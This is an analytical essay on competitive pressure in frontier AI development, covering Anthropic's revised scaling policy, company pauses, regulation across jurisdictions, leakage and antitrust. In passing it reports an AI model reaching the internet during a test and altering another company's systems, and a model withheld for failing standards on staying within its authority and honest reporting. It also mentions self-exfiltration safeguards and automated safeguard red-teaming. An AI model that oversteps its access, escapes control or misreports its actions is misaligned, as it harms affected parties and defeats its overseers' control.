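GovAI's researchers were unhappy at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and invoke the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option because invoking the clause would have tempted the company to argue that its extra risk was small even when it wasn't. But they thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals.

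Anthropic has replaced the promise with regular reports on the risk from its models and a roadmap of safety goals. One goal was to build an automated system that finds ways past its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. That is some evidence that setting achievable targets helps get work done. However, Anthropic both chose the target and judged the result, which is GovAI's main worry about the new arrangement.

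### What Anthropic still promises

A conditional commitment is a promise to take a safety measure if other developers take a comparable one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has three promises that depend on competitors. The first two in the table apply only to "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress.

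| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue convincingly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall protection, as far as it can tell | Yes, until it does |
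| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

The table has no row for a close race in which one competitor is careless. This is the situation Anthropic expects, and the one in which the public would most want someone to stop.

Anthropic's promise for when it leads may seldom apply. According to 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei says the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and the policy doesn't define "soon". The promise to match careful competitors is fragile because it requires all of them to be careful. If Anthropic had five such competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five had them would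 be only about a third. The promise to adopt a rival's better safeguard is the easiest to trigger, but it mostly covers improvements that take few resources.

Karnofsky accepts that these commitments signal intentions and don't solve the coordination problem. He didn't want Anthropic's obligations to depend on facts about rivals that it can't observe. The commitments could still have some effect if several companies made similar ones and published evidence about their safeguards, because each company's evidence could then trigger what the others had promised to do.

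The policy also allows Anthropic to pause in other situations, and the company has since done so. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes him on two other delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

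Anthropic still slowed down after giving up the promise, but six weeks is much shorter than the pause of perhaps years that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require. A company can also accept a delay more easily when it chooses the length itself.

### Would a pause work as an alarm?

It is hard to dismiss a company as merely seeking publicity when it gives up revenue because it thinks its own technology is dangerous. GovAI thinks that a pause could have prompted governments and competitors to act together, and that a report admitting high risk won't get the same reaction.

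Karnofsky thought that, in the political climate of early 2026, a company that stopped alone would look alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also argued that a company near the front is a more credible advocate for slowing everyone down than one that seems to be losing.

Support for slowing AI development grew faster than this reasoning allowed for. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training and that the industry might have to "pace" AI development. In September, Amodei called for slower development. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter to the US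 government.

The accident probably did more to change minds than OpenAI's pause. But the episode weakens the claim that a company will look foolish if it stops, at least when it can point to something that went wrong.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay. The delay may not have caused the rise, since rumours were also circulating that Anthropic had found a way to use AI against encryption. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that caution always lowers a company's share price.

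### Who counts as less careful?

Anthropic's argument works only if the companies that would overtake it are less careful than it is. Every developer can say this about the others, but at most one can be the most careful. If several believe it, each has a reason to keep going and nobody slows down.

Anthropic has better grounds than most developers for calling itself a safe AI lab, since it ranked first overall in the Future of Life Institute's summer index, though not on the two general safety benchmarks. But Nolan reports that shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading in November, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab.

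The new policy has some protection against self-serving judgements. If Anthropic decides that the industry's risk is high and cites rivals as part of its reason for going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to warn the public. If the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. This makes a self-serving judgement more awkward, but everyone who must approve the report is part of Anthropic's own governance.

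GovAI also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promise without adopting the new reporting. The similar retreats by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are consistent with that fear, but the Future of Life Institute's index doesn't show that Anthropic's change caused them. Karnofsky replies that nobody would have kept such promises anyway, and that regulators are better off knowing this.

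### Does a careful competitor speed up the race?

Anthropic has to build frontier models to set an example at the frontier, which gives its rivals another company to beat. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

In the 2013 model, a cautious team may lose its safety benefit if its entry speeds up the race even slightly. If four hostile teams are racing with *μ* = 1.5 and no information about capabilities, each chooses a safety level of *s* = 0.375, so the risk is 62.5%. A fifth team that takes complete precautions is slowed so much that it wins only about 1.4% of the time, and the risk falls to 61.7%. That gain disappears if the fifth team's arrival makes the others cut their safety to about 0.367, but it grows if they copy even a little of its caution.

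A careful company's effect on its rivals can easily matter more than its own chance of winning. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because Anthropic's idea of good safety is still badly inadequate. He also stresses Amodei's concession that a company can push others to do better without being in the lead, although its effect is weaker. If that is right, Anthropic could stay slightly behind and keep much of its influence.

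Amodei argues that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits of AI. This is a reason to stay in the race, but it doesn't show that a careful company has to be at the front.

### Have leaders pulled rivals upward?

Amodei says recruitment is one way good practices spread. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, other companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for researchers, but he doesn't name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may cite a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

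The clearest documented case of one developer copying another's restraint involves embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to using them in September. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported on 12 September that Altman had said OpenAI would match the commitment. Johnson reports that Anthropic has since brought in the AI evaluation group METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. This looks like genuine copying because OpenAI named the example it was following, though promising to use embedded evaluators is easier than actually using them.

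Safety frameworks spread more widely, though partly because of the promises to governments described earlier. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own. According to GovAI, many companies based theirs on Anthropic's, and California, New York and the EU later drew on the idea in their rules. Anthropic also says that some companies now use classifiers like its own to guard against biological weapons. That would be better evidence of improved safety than a written policy, but Anthropic doesn't name the companies.

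Examples of a developer slowing down because a rival did are harder to find. When OpenAI announced its training pause in August, Anthropic saw no need to follow. In late September, OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026) reports that the model had missed the company's own standards for staying within its authority and telling users clearly what it had done. OpenAI didn't need a rival's example to make that decision. It also launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which was almost as good at coding and computer use for a fifth of the price, so the delay probably hurt it less than it might seem.

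The timing of Anthropic's November delay proves little about whether OpenAI followed its example. According to 爱范儿, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on the day of the announcement calling on AI companies to set safety standards for superintelligence together. They must have written most of it beforehand. In September, Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman accepted that a greater focus on safety would have downsides and thought it worthwhile anyway, but he didn't commit OpenAI to matching a particular delay.

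Developers have copied policies, classifiers and outside evaluators more readily than delays. This is roughly what we would expect from the race models, because a written policy or an evaluator does little to reduce a company's lead.

Anthropic plans to do much less alone than it wants all developers to do. Nolan reports that Amodei wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself.

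## Can regulation and agreements remove the disadvantage?

A developer that restricts its models may lose customers to rivals with weaker safeguards. If a law or an agreement holds those rivals to the same standard, customers have less reason to leave, and those who still leave get a safer product than the rivals would otherwise have offered.

In the earlier example of a million ordinary users, a restriction cut expected harm from 10 a year to 6.4, even though a fifth of the users left, most of them for a rival with a harm rate of 20 per million. Suppose a new law makes the rival adopt similar restrictions, so that its rate falls to 8 per million and only 5% of the careful developer's users leave. Expected harm among the original million then falls to about 4.1. Among the rival's own million customers it falls from 20 to 8, a reduction more than three times the 3.6 that the careful developer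 achieved alone.

A rule that leaves out some rivals loses much of this benefit, though how much depends on who is trying to avoid it. Suppose ten companies offer equally good models and a rule covers nine. A bank that leaves one of the nine will probably switch to another of them, so for banks the rule works almost as well as if it covered everyone. A criminal, however, will look for the tenth company. In the earlier example of 1,000 would-be attackers, a rule that cut their success rate to 0.1% everywhere would reduce successful attacks from 10 a year to 1. If 900 of them find one uncovered model with which 1% succeed, there will be 9.1 successful attacks a year, the same as when the careful developer acted alone.

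A rule also achieves little if nobody can check who obeys it. A company that only pretends to comply can keep selling the less restricted product and taking customers from honest companies. The standard can also be too weak. In the example, a legal limit of 25 harms per million would change nothing, because both companies already meet it.

### How much leaks in climate policy?

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades. When one country charges its factories for carbon emissions, some production may move to countries that don't. The leakage rate is the rise in emissions abroad divided by the fall at home.

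Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?*, pooled 310 estimates of carbon leakage from 25 modelling studies. Leakage, the share of a country's emissions cuts offset by increases abroad, typically ranged from 5% to 25% and averaged 14%. At that average, a country that cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes still lowers global emissions by 86. Evidence from actual trade is, if anything, more reassuring. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, found no evidence that Europe's emissions trading system caused leakage. But permits were cheap for much of that time, and industries exposed to foreign competition got many of them free, so a stricter policy might leak more.

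The same measure works for the AI examples. For ordinary users, harm fell by 6.8 on the developer's own service and 3.2 reappeared at the rival, a leakage rate of 47%. For misusers the rate was 91%, rising to 182% when the rival's model was twice as easy to misuse. These figures are invented, so they aren't evidence that AI safety measures leak more than climate policy does, but there are reasons to expect that they do. A software company can sometimes change models by editing a few lines of code, while moving a steelworks takes years. Misusers also look for the model that is easiest to misuse, whereas steel buyers don't look for the dirtiest steel.

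A border charge makes importers pay roughly what a domestic producer would have paid for its carbon. In the studies that Branger and Quirion pooled, leakage averaged 6% with such a charge. The EU began applying one to steel, cement and several other imports in January 2026. Some leakage remains because a region that burns less coal and oil lowers their world price, which encourages others to burn more. Similarly, an AI developer that slows down could leave more chips for its rivals to buy.

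The closest equivalent for AI is to make safety a condition of selling in a market, whoever made the model. This could work well for a foreign company that sells access from its own computers, but a downloadable model is harder to stop than steel at a port because it is a file that anyone can copy. Keeping out 99 of 100 shipments of dirty steel prevents most of the emissions, but blocking the same share of downloads may prevent very little harm if the remaining one goes to a capable attacker. An attacker can also work from outside the country that has the rule, for example by using a model that nobody sells in France to break into a French hospital.

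MacCarthy thinks people give up on enforcement too easily. Most users get open weights from a hosting site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies like Amazon and Google, and American law can reach all of these companies. Banning a model that had failed its safety tests would push it underground, and few ordinary companies would use it there. He is probably right about ordinary companies but less convincing about determined attackers, who need only one copy. A ban might still deter opportunists who use whatever is easiest to get.

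### What the current rules demand

| Rule | Main demand | Open-weight models | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess severe risks and reduce them | Covered | Covered if they sell in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | No exemption | No exemption |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | Modelled on California's law | Covered if the model operates in New York |
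| US federal review | Voluntary testing before release | Reportedly exempt | Reportedly not the focus |

The EU's rules are the most demanding. Their heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that the AI Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission says these duties affect a small number of companies. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

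The Code has no general exemption for open weights. In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, signatories promise safeguards that withstand attempts to retrain the model, taking into account how they plan to release it. This is hard to achieve for an open-weight model because attackers can undo current protections in minutes. Its developer might have to show that the model would be acceptably safe without them.

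The Commission has also been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California relies mainly on disclosure. Its law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and puts its main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

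The law sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer with strict safeguards and one with weak ones can both comply. It does make promises harder to break quietly, because a company that ignores its own framework is breaking the law. The company can still change the framework if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. Making frameworks binding also gives companies' lawyers a reason to recommend promising less.

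New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it. The amended law closely follows California's in many respects but adds requirements such as disclosing who owns the developer (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The state's financial regulator will also be able to write more detailed rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so New York may eventually require more than California does.

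AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* (2026) reports that the law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. A company in Hangzhou that sells there would therefore have the same duties as one in San Francisco, provided it meets the law's other conditions. However, it may be harder to collect a fine from a developer with no American office.

Such fines are small in any case. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut New York's maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's limit is $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of that, while a 3% EU fine would be $600 million. Only the EU fine is large enough to affect whether a company skips an expensive safeguard.

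### The federal review

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary arrangement in which a developer can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order says that none of this authorises a mandatory licence.

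Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over fears for American competitiveness, and cut the planned review period from 90 days to 30.

Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Three people familiar with it told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026) that it focuses on the best American models, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and leaves out open-weight ones. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported the same exemption for open-weight models from American companies.

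A review of all the leading closed models would give customers little reason to switch, because those who leave one closed model seem to move mostly to another. But it would leave out the models that attackers can most easily strip of safeguards.

The exemption could even reward a company for publishing its weights. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a security test, a contractor's mistake let it reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would therefore escape the review if the exemption works as reported. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies. He agrees with them that banning open models as a class would be a mistake, but doesn't think this is a reason to leave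 them untested.

It is also unclear how voluntary the review is. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reports that in June the government was pressing Meta to join testing that OpenAI and Google had already accepted. MacCarthy thinks companies cooperate partly because the government could otherwise restrict their exports, as it did to Anthropic that same month. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. A rule that companies can't safely refuse may bind them as firmly as a law, but an official can change it without a vote, so a company that invests in meeting it can't be sure its rivals will face the same demands next year.

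### Can a company point to a rival's model?

Even a rule that covers every developer can let safety standards fall if its benchmark for each model is what rivals already sell. The texts differ on this.

California comes closest to ruling out comparisons with rivals' models. It uses the pre-AI baseline described earlier, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore disregard dangerous instructions that are already in a library book, but not instructions that are available only from a rival's chatbot.

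The exclusion covers only what a model tells people, so it doesn't excuse an AI agent that carries out a cyberattack by itself. Because companies write their own frameworks, the law does not expressly forbid a clause like OpenAI's, which lets the company relax its safeguards when a rival's are weaker. A developer might also argue that its model did not "materially contribute" to an attack if the attacker could have used another one. It is hard to predict whether a court would accept that.

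The EU's Code allows comparisons in two places. A company can do less testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It must show that it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question, that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and that no known difference between them would materially increase the risk. It can then skip the outside evaluators for that risk, along with some routine updates and public summaries.

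The comparison saves the company paperwork and tests, but the company must still keep the risk acceptable. The reference model must also be acceptably safe as far as anyone can reasonably tell. A careless rival's model would therefore not qualify under the Code, whereas a rival's carelessness is what triggers OpenAI's clause. The company also needs enough information, including the model's weights, to assess the reference model fully, which rules out most competitors' closed models.

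The Code makes an exception for models that were already on sale when it appeared in July 2025. They can serve as references without a full assessment, though this matters less as they fall further behind newer models. The Code also lets companies disregard minor increases in capability, which might allow the gradual rise in risk described earlier. But a model that used the shortcut has skipped part of the full assessment, so it apparently can't become the reference for the next one. If regulators read the text that way, small increases shouldn't accumulate for long.

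The other comparison concerns security. The Code does not require developers to protect a model from theft if at least one open-weight model is more capable. A thief would gain little by stealing a model when a better one can be downloaded, so Williams and colleagues read this as permission to compare security risks with those of open models. They were less sure whether EU law allows the same comparison for safety risks.

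Given the lags measured in 2026, a model that leads the world at release could lose this protection within about four to eight months. Most companies would still guard it for commercial reasons. But the same part of the Code also covers measures to stop a model from copying itself to outside computers, such as running it in an isolated environment, and those could lapse too. A model that gets out can do damage even if it is worse than the best open one.

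The federal review apparently uses an absolute threshold for hacking ability, since the order doesn't mention comparing models with those of competitors. The tests are classified and the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders can't tell whether officials are more lenient toward a model when a similar one is already available.

### Who would check?

AI companies disagree about how much power an American regulator should have. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress eventually require CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could stop or reverse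 a release.

OpenAI's version would equalise the cost of testing, because every covered company would go through it, but companies could still respond to the results with different degrees of caution. Suppose two companies get the same bad result. One holds its model back for three months to add safeguards, while the other publishes the finding and its response, as OpenAI's plan requires, and releases immediately. The first company loses three months of sales, as it would today, although embarrassment or the threat of a lawsuit might make the second hesitate.

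A veto would solve that problem, but it needs tests good enough to justify using it. Khan (2026), who critiques OpenAI's plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that there are no agreed ways to measure loss of control or AI systems' progress in improving themselves. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop these measures with the companies it measures. OpenAI also wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress does this before the tests exist, the state rules will disappear before the federal ones work.

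Checking is also difficult under the existing laws. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, though they must keep the originals for five years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the federal review, too, should rest on verifiable evidence instead of trust in institutions. The EU has the best starting point, because signatories of the Code give its AI Office full versions of their risk reports, redacted only where national security law requires it. The experts who drafted the Code still wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and complained that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier developments.

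### Agreements without a law

Companies can coordinate before governments require it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its members have since agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This is useful and relatively easy, because warning a rival about a new jailbreak loses a company no customers. Agreeing to hold back a finished model is harder because it might lose many. Williams and colleagues report that the forum sees a possible benefit in common practices for judging marginal risk, but it is still unclear what those practices would contain.

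Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

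The Call therefore has all three weaknesses. Close competitors are missing from it, each company can decide when testing is appropriate, and it sets no common standard. The shared alerts may be more useful than the rest, since a company that learns how a rival's model escaped a test can fix the same flaw in its own model.

Company leaders such as Amodei and Altman have also said they want everyone to slow down. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, but Amodei wants all developers to wait 60 to 90. The difference roughly indicates how much restraint he thinks one company can sustain alone. OpenAI wrote in its plan for Congress that no single lab should decide the pace.

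A company risks little by promising to slow down if everyone else does, because each company can wait for the others. Anthropic's written conditional commitments go further, but they also depend on what competitors do. Such statements are still useful to legislators, because a company that has publicly asked for a common rule will find it awkward to lobby against one.

### What competition law forbids

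If the largest AI companies all want a slower pace, they could in principle sign an agreement to release products later, but their lawyers would probably object. The Sherman Act, America's main competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and such a pact could easily look like one.

Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. An American engineers' association forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument, because the law doesn't let an industry restrict competition on the ground that competition itself is harmful.

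Authorities have reason to be suspicious of joint standards. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers could likewise agree on a modest safety standard and promise each other not to exceed it.

Public offers can cause legal trouble too. In 2006, the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for using a call with investors to invite its main competitor to end a price war. The comparison is loose, because an executive who offers to pause if rivals do is talking about safety rather than prices, but the legal risk explains why such offers tend to be vague.

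Antitrust law is a bigger obstacle to joint delays than to other kinds of cooperation. Companies in many industries write technical safety standards together, and courts usually weigh the benefits of these standards against any harm to competition. OpenAI wants Congress to provide "legal certainty" for companies that share threat intelligence, test methods, lessons from incidents and best practices, but its list does not include joint delays. The safest route to a joint delay is for a government to order it, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

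### Do common rules protect the biggest companies?

A large company can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. If tests, audits and paperwork cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 0.025% for one with $20 billion. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. OpenAI says it doesn't want to lock today's industry structure into law, but its plan leaves open where the threshold would be and who would pay.

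Secrecy makes this worse. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big companies have read the federal framework, while the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A start-up can't prepare for a review if it hasn't seen the rules. This is a good reason to publish the rules, as a coalition from the left and right has asked, but not a reason to have no rules.

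The usual reply is that the rules exempt small companies. California's revenue threshold exempts them from most duties, and the EU's Code lets smaller firms write shorter reports and ask the AI Office for help. But these exemptions also let customers and attackers escape the rules by using those companies' models. A small company with wealthy investors and hardly any revenue could publish a very dangerous model. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need another law. From January 2027, a state agency will review the law's definitions every year.

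Thresholds based on what a model can do avoid some of this conflict. A start-up would have the same duties as Google if its model were dangerous, and none if it were harmless. The government could run the tests itself so that companies aren't shut out of the market by the cost of testing. Khan thinks this might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors, given that there are only about five frontier developers.

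The Code gives established companies a less obvious advantage. A developer automatically has the information it needs to use its own earlier model as a safe reference, so a company that has passed one full assessment may have lighter duties for its next similar model. A newcomer with no earlier model has to do the full assessment unless it can use a sufficiently documented open-weight model as its reference.

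### Do they favour developers abroad?

The White House shortened its review because it feared that American companies would lose ground to foreign ones. If foreign open-weight models are four months behind, a 30-day review uses about a quarter of a developer's lead, and a 90-day review uses about three quarters. If they are eight months behind, those shares are halved. The actual loss is smaller, because the developer can keep testing the model and working on its successor during the review.

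The fear is more reasonable when a rule applies only to domestic companies, as the federal review apparently does in practice. An American business that finds the reviewed models too slow to arrive or too restricted can download a Chinese model that doesn't need US government approval. The exemption for foreign models creates that disadvantage, and the government could reduce it by covering them too. EU rules already cover foreign companies that sell there.

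Governments can also use their own purchasing to reduce the disadvantage. OpenAI wants federal agencies to stop using frontier models that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, and the House committee chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work. The two proposals overlap, but OpenAI's has the advantage that a foreign developer could qualify by having its model evaluated. A developer that only wants American start-ups to download its model for free may not care about either proposal.

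MacCarthy would go further and make safety tests a condition of access to the whole American market, for both open and closed models. He argues that this would also give the United States leverage in its safety talks with China, which were due to begin in September. If Chinese developers had to pass the tests anyway, their government would have more reason to help design them. But China could refuse and let its companies concentrate on other markets, where anyone who wanted to attack an American target could still get their models.
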